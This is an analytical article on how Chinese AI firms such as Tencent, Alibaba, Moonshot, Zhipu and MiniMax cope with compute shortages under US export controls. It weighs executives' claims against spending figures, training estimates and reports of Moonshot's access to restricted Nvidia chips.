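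Much of what they talked about doesn't fit the idea that they were lobbying for H200 imports, though. The imports would not give China better lithography machines or make its researchers bolder. If anything, Yao's emphasis on lithography and Lin's interest in designing models and chips together supported Beijing's policy of self-sufficiency. Semafor also reported that Beijing was about to approve the imports, which leaves less reason to lobby, unless earlier lobbying had brought the approval about.

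Wu had also described the shortage to investors on an earnings call two months earlier, so it was more than a story for officials. Lin and Yao probably knew that officials would hear about the panel and may have been glad of it, but one analyst's guess is poor evidence of a coordinated campaign. If there was a campaign, it had limited success, since Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports ten months later.

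### Tencent's next model

By the summer of 2026, Tencent had stopped saying that it had enough chips for its own models. In August Tang Daosheng, the head of its cloud business, responded in an internal company magazine to criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI. He said a serious company-wide shortage of compute had delayed both model training and products, as Zheng (2026) reported in *Tencent executive responds to doubts that "Tencent is slow at AI"*. He had an obvious reason to blame hardware instead of management, but his readers were colleagues who could see how many chips they had and would probably have noticed a large exaggeration.

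Tencent was already spending heavily to fix its compute shortage. Its capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to Zhidongxi's *Capital spending soars 528%* (2026). It also paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for compute. In three months, the company went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt.

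Two days before Tencent's November earnings call, the US published its rule on remote access to chips. "It sets everyone back in China", Lau told analysts. He said "everyone is actually having less compute, advanced compute, to work with", regardless of when they had started leasing or building capacity abroad, ABC News reported. This was partly reassuring for Tencent's shareholders, because Tencent was late to spend on this scale and Lau was telling them that competitors who had moved earlier would lose their advantage.

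Lau expected the next version of Hunyuan to take longer but gave no date. Tencent had released a major version about every two months in 2026, according to ifeng's *Tencent: chip limits mean the next model will take longer to train* (2026), and the latest, Hy4, came out in mid-November. At that pace, the next would be due around mid-January 2027. A delay of a few weeks could have many causes, but a six-month gap would be good evidence that he was right.

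The rest of the business seemed safer. *Xiaowei has 30 million daily users* (Weixi, 2026), an account of the call, reports that Lau expected no immediate effect on inference or cloud revenue, although Tencent had left some of its prepaid compute contracts. Tencent can also use other developers' models. Its AI assistant for office work, WorkBuddy, has more than 10 million daily users, and Lau described it as the largest customer of almost every Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). WorkBuddy would therefore still have a good model if Hunyuan were late, unless the rule also delayed the other developers.

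Tencent's own choices may account for some of the delay. In May 2025 its management said renting out GPUs was a low priority while they were scarce. Yet its revenue from GPU rental grew by more than 30% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the period in which Tang complained about the shortage. If the rented chips were suitable for training, which they may not have been, Tencent could have trained its models faster by renting out fewer.

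Lau saw domestic chips as the long-term solution. He expected training to keep getting more efficient and Chinese suppliers to take over more of the inference work, according to TMTPost's *Tencent: may need longer to launch the next version of its model* (2026). His plan in 2023 was similar, as he hoped to use weaker chips for inference and keep the best for training, but Tencent can now replace fewer of its best chips.

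### Alibaba's warning and its own chips

On 19 November, a day after Lau, Wu warned analysts that Alibaba might invest less and lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% the following year, well below the 53% growth of the July–September quarter. Caixin's *Alibaba cuts short-term cloud growth forecast because of chip controls* (2026) treats this as a lowered forecast, while Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) describes the range as unchanged.

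Alibaba doesn't yet seem to be cutting back. It invested 50.5 billion yuan in that quarter, 60% more than a year earlier. This was less than the previous quarter's 67.8 billion yuan, but the new rule came later, so it can't explain the fall. Over the two quarters, Alibaba spent the equivalent of almost a third of its original three-year budget. Rao (2026) reported in *Cloud profit doubles* that the company attributed the year-on-year increase partly to higher component prices, so some of it bought no extra compute.

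Wu also kept his goal of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. At the latest quarterly rate, the cloud division brings in about $37 billion a year, some of it from other parts of Alibaba. Even if all of it came from outside customers, it would have to grow by nearly 30% a year to reach the goal. The low end of Wu's forecast is therefore probably too slow, but the high end may be fast enough. He expects growth to return to 50% or more in the second half of 2028, when Alibaba should have many more Chinese chips.

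Most of those chips are supposed to come from T-Head. In September Wu presented its Zhenwu V900 as the "most powerful" AI chip in China. Alibaba plans to release it commercially in the first quarter of 2027. An earlier chip, the Zhenwu M890, is already available to cloud customers in a "supernode", a group of chips connected by links fast enough for them to work almost like one machine. Alibaba says the system can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters, somewhat larger than DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

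Running a model is easier than training one, so Wu's statements about training matter more. He told analysts that Alibaba was already training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips, and that these chips would fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. He expected T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, and said Alibaba would also buy chips for inference from other Chinese manufacturers.

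Alibaba owns a chip designer, T-Head, as well as a cloud business and a model developer. This gives it options that Tencent and DeepSeek don't have. Its model researchers can tell T-Head years in advance what calculations they will need, which is the kind of cooperation that Liang complained Chinese chip designers lacked. T-Head has a guaranteed first customer and can find faults in its chips by using them for Alibaba's work before outside customers depend on them. The cloud business can still earn money from chips that aren't good enough for training by renting them out. Alibaba also keeps the profit it would otherwise pay to Nvidia, and Wu expects this to raise cloud margins considerably by 2028.

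Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, designs chips but depends on other companies to make them, so it probably has to compete with Huawei for China's scarce production capacity. Wu plans to invest more in the domestic supply chain, and according to TMTPost's *Wu Yongming: target of more than 20 GW of global data centres may be lowered* (2026), he expects spending to be highest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. He doesn't expect cloud growth to recover until late 2028, which suggests he doesn't think T-Head can quickly replace the missing Nvidia chips.

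Wu also had a reason to praise the chips. Caixin had reported on 11 November, eight days before the call, that Alibaba would list T-Head as a separate company, so T-Head's future shareholders were part of his audience. The next Qwen model will provide the first strong evidence about Wu's account of T-Head's progress. His account will look reasonable if Alibaba trains the model mainly on Zhenwu chips and it keeps up with Chinese competitors trained on Nvidia chips.

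Until supply improves, Alibaba also has to decide who gets the best chips. Wu said T-Head's flagship products would go first to Alibaba's own models and to "key deep cooperation partners". Control over allocation gives Alibaba considerable power over smaller developers, including Moonshot, which gets chips from Alibaba but competes with Alibaba's Qwen models.

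## The founders of Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have far less money than Alibaba and Tencent, and none of them owns a chip designer like Alibaba's T-Head. Their leaders rarely criticise American policy in public. They mostly talk about getting more out of the chips they have, a message that would also reassure investors in a start-up short of compute. Moonshot has published enough technical detail to support much of what it says about efficiency, but it reportedly trained its strongest model, Kimi K3, on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips.

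### Moonshot's H800s

On 6 November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of its K2 model. Five days later its founder, Yang Zhilin, and his colleagues took questions on Reddit. The team wrote that it used H800s, chips the US had barred from sale to China two years earlier. It acknowledged that American rivals had better chips and more of them, but said it made full use of every card.

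News reports had put the cost of training K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. Yang replied that this was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). The low figure flattered his company, so his refusal to endorse it makes him more believable.

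Such a number could come from a standard estimate, in which training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or word fragment. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameter.

*Kimi K2*, the model's technical report (Kimi Team, 2025), gives 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so training took an estimated 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. The same estimate for DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, is 3.3 × 10²⁴. If Moonshot's H800s worked as fast as DeepSeek's, K2 took about 2.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.1 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. The $4.6 million figure is therefore about right for renting the chips for one successful run of the base model,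 but far too low for the cost of developing it.

### Half the tokens, half the compute

Yang gave a technical talk at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he said an optimiser called Muon had doubled Moonshot's "token efficiency", the amount a model learns from each token.

An optimiser is the procedure that determines how a model's parameters change after each training step. The usual one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters together, evening out the change across it so that a few strong patterns in the data don't dominate the weaker ones.

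A model that learns twice as much from each token needs half as many tokens to reach the same level, and with the same number of active parameters, it also needs half the compute. At that rate, matching K2 with AdamW would have taken 31 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 2.6 million more chip-hours than K2 took. Moonshot seems to have used the gain to train a better model rather than shorten the run, since K2 trained on slightly more text than V3.

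Muon also risked causing failed training runs, which could have wiped out the saving. A model's attention mechanism scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, and under Muon some of these scores grew out of control. In a test run of a model with 9 billion active parameters, they passed 1,000, a level at which training often becomes unstable and may have to restart. Moonshot fixed this by shrinking the responsible parameters whenever a score went above 100. According to the Kimi Team, K2 then finished training without any sudden jumps in error. For a company with few spare chips, avoiding a failed run may matter as much as the optimiser's speed.

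The twofold gain is less certain for K2 itself than for the smaller models on which Moonshot compared the two optimisers, because nobody trains a trillion-parameter model twice to check. The gain also may not narrow the gap with the United States, because Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published Muon in 2024 and any American company can use it. The Kimi Team says it wants token efficiency because good human-written text is scarce, a shortage that better access to chips wouldn't fix.

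Other parts of K2's design look more like responses to scarce compute. Each layer has 384 "experts", or groups of parameters, and uses eight at a time, whereas V3 uses eight of 256. In Moonshot's small-scale experiments, models with this greater sparsity reached the same error with about 13% less compute. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, the units that score relevance. Twice as many would have reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2% but raised the compute needed to run the model on long texts by 83%.

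Moonshot wrote its cluster software so that training could run on any multiple of 256 chips, because the number available often changes during a project. A company with a large cluster reserved for one model would have less need for this flexibility.

Yang's talk also covered Kimi Linear, an experimental design for long texts. In ordinary "full" attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear beat full attention on long tasks and ran six to ten times as fast. But the published version had only 48 billion parameters, and MiniMax had trouble with similar methods in larger models.

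Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, connected this research to the chip shortage more directly than Yang did. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, she said "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, quotes her as adding that this had forced the company to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency. She didn't say whether the shortage came from export controls or a lack of money, though for a start-up of Moonshot's size it was probably both.

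### The chips behind Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. It was the largest open-weight model in the world, with 2.7 trillion parameters according to Gordon, or 2.8 trillion according to The Next Web. Moonshot described it as competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, which had come out five weeks earlier. Analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model at that level until early 2027.

According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Several of Bloomberg's sources identified the chips as H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but didn't deny the arrangement, and it wouldn't say which chips were used.

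A cluster of that size could repeat K2's main training run in less than six days, assuming that each chip did as much useful work as one of DeepSeek's H800s. In three months it could do about 17 times as much computation as that run required. Moonshot hasn't published how long K3 took to train, so these figures only indicate scale, but the company clearly scaled up its compute as soon as it could. Yutong Zhang's remark is a fair description of how Moonshot built K2 but a poor explanation of K3.

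The cluster's location is unknown. If the chips were H200s, the most likely legal explanation is that they were in a data centre outside China, because Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports in November. The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips abroad and leased the capacity to customers in China.

Even with this cluster, Moonshot didn't have enough compute for its users. On 20 July, four days after the launch, it stopped selling new subscriptions. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 Sold Out in 48 Hours. That’s the Compute Story* (Park, 2026) quotes the company's post on X, which said that demand over the previous 48 hours had "pushed close to the limits of our current capacity". Moonshot promised to let in new subscribers gradually as it added capacity. It gave up revenue by turning away paying customers, so the pause is stronger evidence of a shortage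 than anything its executives told an audience. It doesn't show that export controls caused the shortage, since a sudden surge in demand can overwhelm a developer in any country.

### Did Moonshot use banned chips?

Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of breaking the export rules. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, he wrote on X that it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, saying it had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, but offered no evidence for that.

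His post makes two claims about chips, with different legal implications. Buying GB300 servers without a licence would break US rules, but using GB300s owned by a Thai company was generally legal in July 2026. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had a way to get Blackwell chips through South-East Asia, but didn't say whether it rented or bought them. I think Moonshot probably did use Blackwells in the region, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it broke US rules or that it trained K3 on those chips.

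A more detailed allegation followed on 10 November. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises financing records that Bloomberg had seen. The records describe an August contract for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, also Blackwells, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The price was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimated to be about four and a half times the American rate.

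The owner of the servers was Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that presents itself online as a DJI drone distributor. It had borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to buy them, using the servers and the Moonshot contract as collateral. The company that sold the servers to Lingmeixin dealt mainly in alcoholic drinks, and the records don't show where it got them.

Moonshot disputed the documents and denied having any business relationship with Lingmeixin or any part in the financing. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers and got no support from it. Super Micro, which makes the servers, also denied doing business with them and said it followed US export rules. None of the three companies explained how the servers reached Qingyang. Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had obtained an export licence. After it asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

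The deletion fits either account, since the entry may have been false or merely embarrassing. Lingmeixin had a motive to exaggerate, because a contract with a famous tenant makes a loan easier to get. Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027 and will have to describe its chip supply in its prospectus, which gave it a motive to deny the contract even if it was real.

If the contract was genuine, it mattered more legally than it did for Moonshot's models. Servers of this type normally hold eight chips, so 32 of them would add 256 chips to the 20,000 Moonshot could already use. Even if each B300 did the work of two or three Hopper chips, Moonshot's compute would grow by about 3%. The price is more informative than the size of the order, because a buyer would pay several times the American rate for so small a cluster only if it were very short of Blackwells.

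### Zhipu and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, alleging that the company had helped modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business, because the company had its own technology for every stage of building a model.

Software and know-how don't replace chips, but Zhipu kept up its pace of development. In July 2025 it released GLM-4.5, one of the best open-weight models of its time. It could still use chips already in China, including in other companies' data centres. Being on the US Entity List probably made Zhipu's compute more expensive and its supply less secure, without cutting it off.

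Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has said little on the record about chips. His clearest remarks came on the day GLM-4.5 launched, when he told CNBC that the model needed only eight H20s to run and that Zhipu had enough computing power and didn't need to buy more chips for the time being. He declined to give the cost of training. "Enough" was the most comfortable answer, because Nvidia couldn't have sold Zhipu H20s without a licence and Zhang was promoting a product whose main attraction was its low price.

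In January 2026, Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. This was a step towards independence from Nvidia, but GLM-Image has only about 16 billion parameters, so it was easier to train than a flagship model like GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion.

### Tang Jie's "intelligence efficiency"

Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, has been more outspoken. At AGI-Next he warned that Chinese successes with open models had created a false impression, and that "our gap might still be widening". His reason was that American companies keep most of their models closed, so a Chinese lead among open models proves little about the whole field. He didn't attribute the gap to chips.

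Six months after Tang's warning, K3, a Chinese open model, came close to the best American model on general sale, which is some evidence against him. But Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected organisations. If American developers hold back their best work, outsiders can't easily tell whether the gap is growing, so Tang's warning is hard to confirm or refute.

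On the panel that followed, Tang argued that developers should judge their work by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of resources invested. A company could increase its training data from 10 terabytes to 30 or 100 and still see some improvement, he said, but it should ask whether the result was worth one or two billion dollars. He called brute-force scaling the "dumbest" way to raise the upper limit of intelligence, in the translation by Geopolitechs, and predicted that a new approach would emerge in 2026.

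Tang's measure is a sensible guide to spending, but it has two problems as a way of comparing companies. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so the result depends on which tests a company chooses. The measure also favours followers. If one developer spends $1 billion to discover a method and reach a new level, and another reaches the same level a year later by copying the method for $100 million, the second counts as ten times as efficient even though it has never been ahead.

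Despite his criticism, Tang said in his talk that Zhipu would probably keep scaling in 2026 while it looked for new designs. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that month and couldn't match the budgets of its American competitors, so a measure that rewards thrift suited it. But he doesn't seem to have adopted the view only for investors. He also said the gap in compute between industry and universities had shrunk from a thousandfold to perhaps tenfold, and he expected universities to produce some of the new ideas.

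### MiniMax and the cost of M1

Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, has said very little in public about export controls. Fortune (2025) noted that there was little public information about him. His most relevant statement comes from a March 2026 conference call on MiniMax's first results as a listed company. He told investors that success in AI "isn't about how much capital or computing power you deploy" but about how fast a company's models improve, which in his view depends on how efficient its research is.

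MiniMax's M1 model, released in June 2025, is the best-known example of that efficiency. The M1 paper describes a design in which seven of every eight layers use "lightning attention", a form of linear attention, and the eighth uses full attention. To generate 100,000 tokens, M1 needed about a quarter of the compute that DeepSeek's R1 did. This saving matters most for reasoning models, which write long chains of text when they serve users and when they learn by trial and error.

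The paper puts the cost of that trial-and-error stage, called reinforcement learning, at $534,700 for three weeks on 512 rented H800s, which works out to about $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the training of the earlier MiniMax model on which the company built M1. Fortune's headline claim that M1 cost 200 times less to train than OpenAI's GPT-4 therefore compares one late stage of M1's training with all of GPT-4's.

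MiniMax then gave up the design and returned to full attention for its next model, M2. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, wrote *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* to answer the many developers who asked about the change. According to VentureBeat, MiniMax had tested several forms of attention that use less compute and found that they made larger models worse at connecting clues scattered across a long document. M2 instead saved compute by using 10 billion active parameters, down from M1's 46 billion. For M3, in 2026, the company turned to sparse attention, which computes attention over only a selection of earlier tokens.

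This history partly supports Yan, since MiniMax kept finding savings and dropped one that harmed its models. But the history also shows why efficiency can't fully replace chips. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a developer can find out only by training large models, which takes compute.

Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO* reports that the company's research and development cost $253 million in 2025, up from $189 million, partly because MiniMax paid more for cloud computing to train its models. The 2025 figure was more than three times its revenue. Yan could fairly say that spending had grown more slowly than sales. But he was also speaking to new shareholders in a company that could never outspend Alibaba, so he had a strong reason not to tell them that capital decides the contest.

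### The start-ups in November 2026

Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, describes Moonshot's effort in early November to rent remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe from neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. This was legal at the time. Ten days later, the US published its rule on remote access, which covers Europe as well as Asia.

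Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre the same week, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the American rate implied by Bloomberg's estimate for the Qingyang servers, that sum would rent about 2,700 Blackwells for the planned length of the disputed contract. The rule's threshold is a few hundred Blackwells, so the operator would almost certainly have needed a licence even without the rule's extra restrictions on Indonesia.

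Moonshot now reportedly expects that the time between its major releases could double. K3 came a year after K2, so a doubling would put K4 in the middle of 2028. The delay would be a matter of months if Moonshot was also counting updates like K2.5 and K2.6, which it released in between, as major releases.

Zhipu's next flagship model is also late, possibly because of a chip shortage that predates the new rule or because of ordinary technical problems. The new rule is unlikely to be the main cause, since a model due in autumn 2026 should have been well into training before the rule took effect.

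Start-ups are more exposed to the rule than Alibaba or Tencent because they own few chips. A company with chips in its own Chinese data centre can keep using them even if Washington restricts new supplies. A company that rents loses its compute when the contract ends, or earlier if the provider decides that a Chinese client isn't worth the trouble of applying for a licence. Because it rents, Moonshot could leave Indonesia without being stuck with a half-built data centre, but it would still have to find the compute somewhere else.

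Moonshot would find it difficult to overcome its compute shortage by spending more. It raised $2 billion in May, about as much as Tencent's capital spending every two weeks in the third quarter. MiniMax has the further problem that it probably wants chips near its customers outside China, who provide more than 70% of its revenue.

That leaves the Chinese cloud companies, which are also short of chips and have their own models to train. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest investors, so it profits if Moonshot does well. But K3 beat Alibaba's Qwen models on important tests, and Bloomberg reported that some people inside Alibaba were disappointed that a rival with similar resources had built the better model. They now have a good argument for keeping more of Alibaba's chips for its own models.
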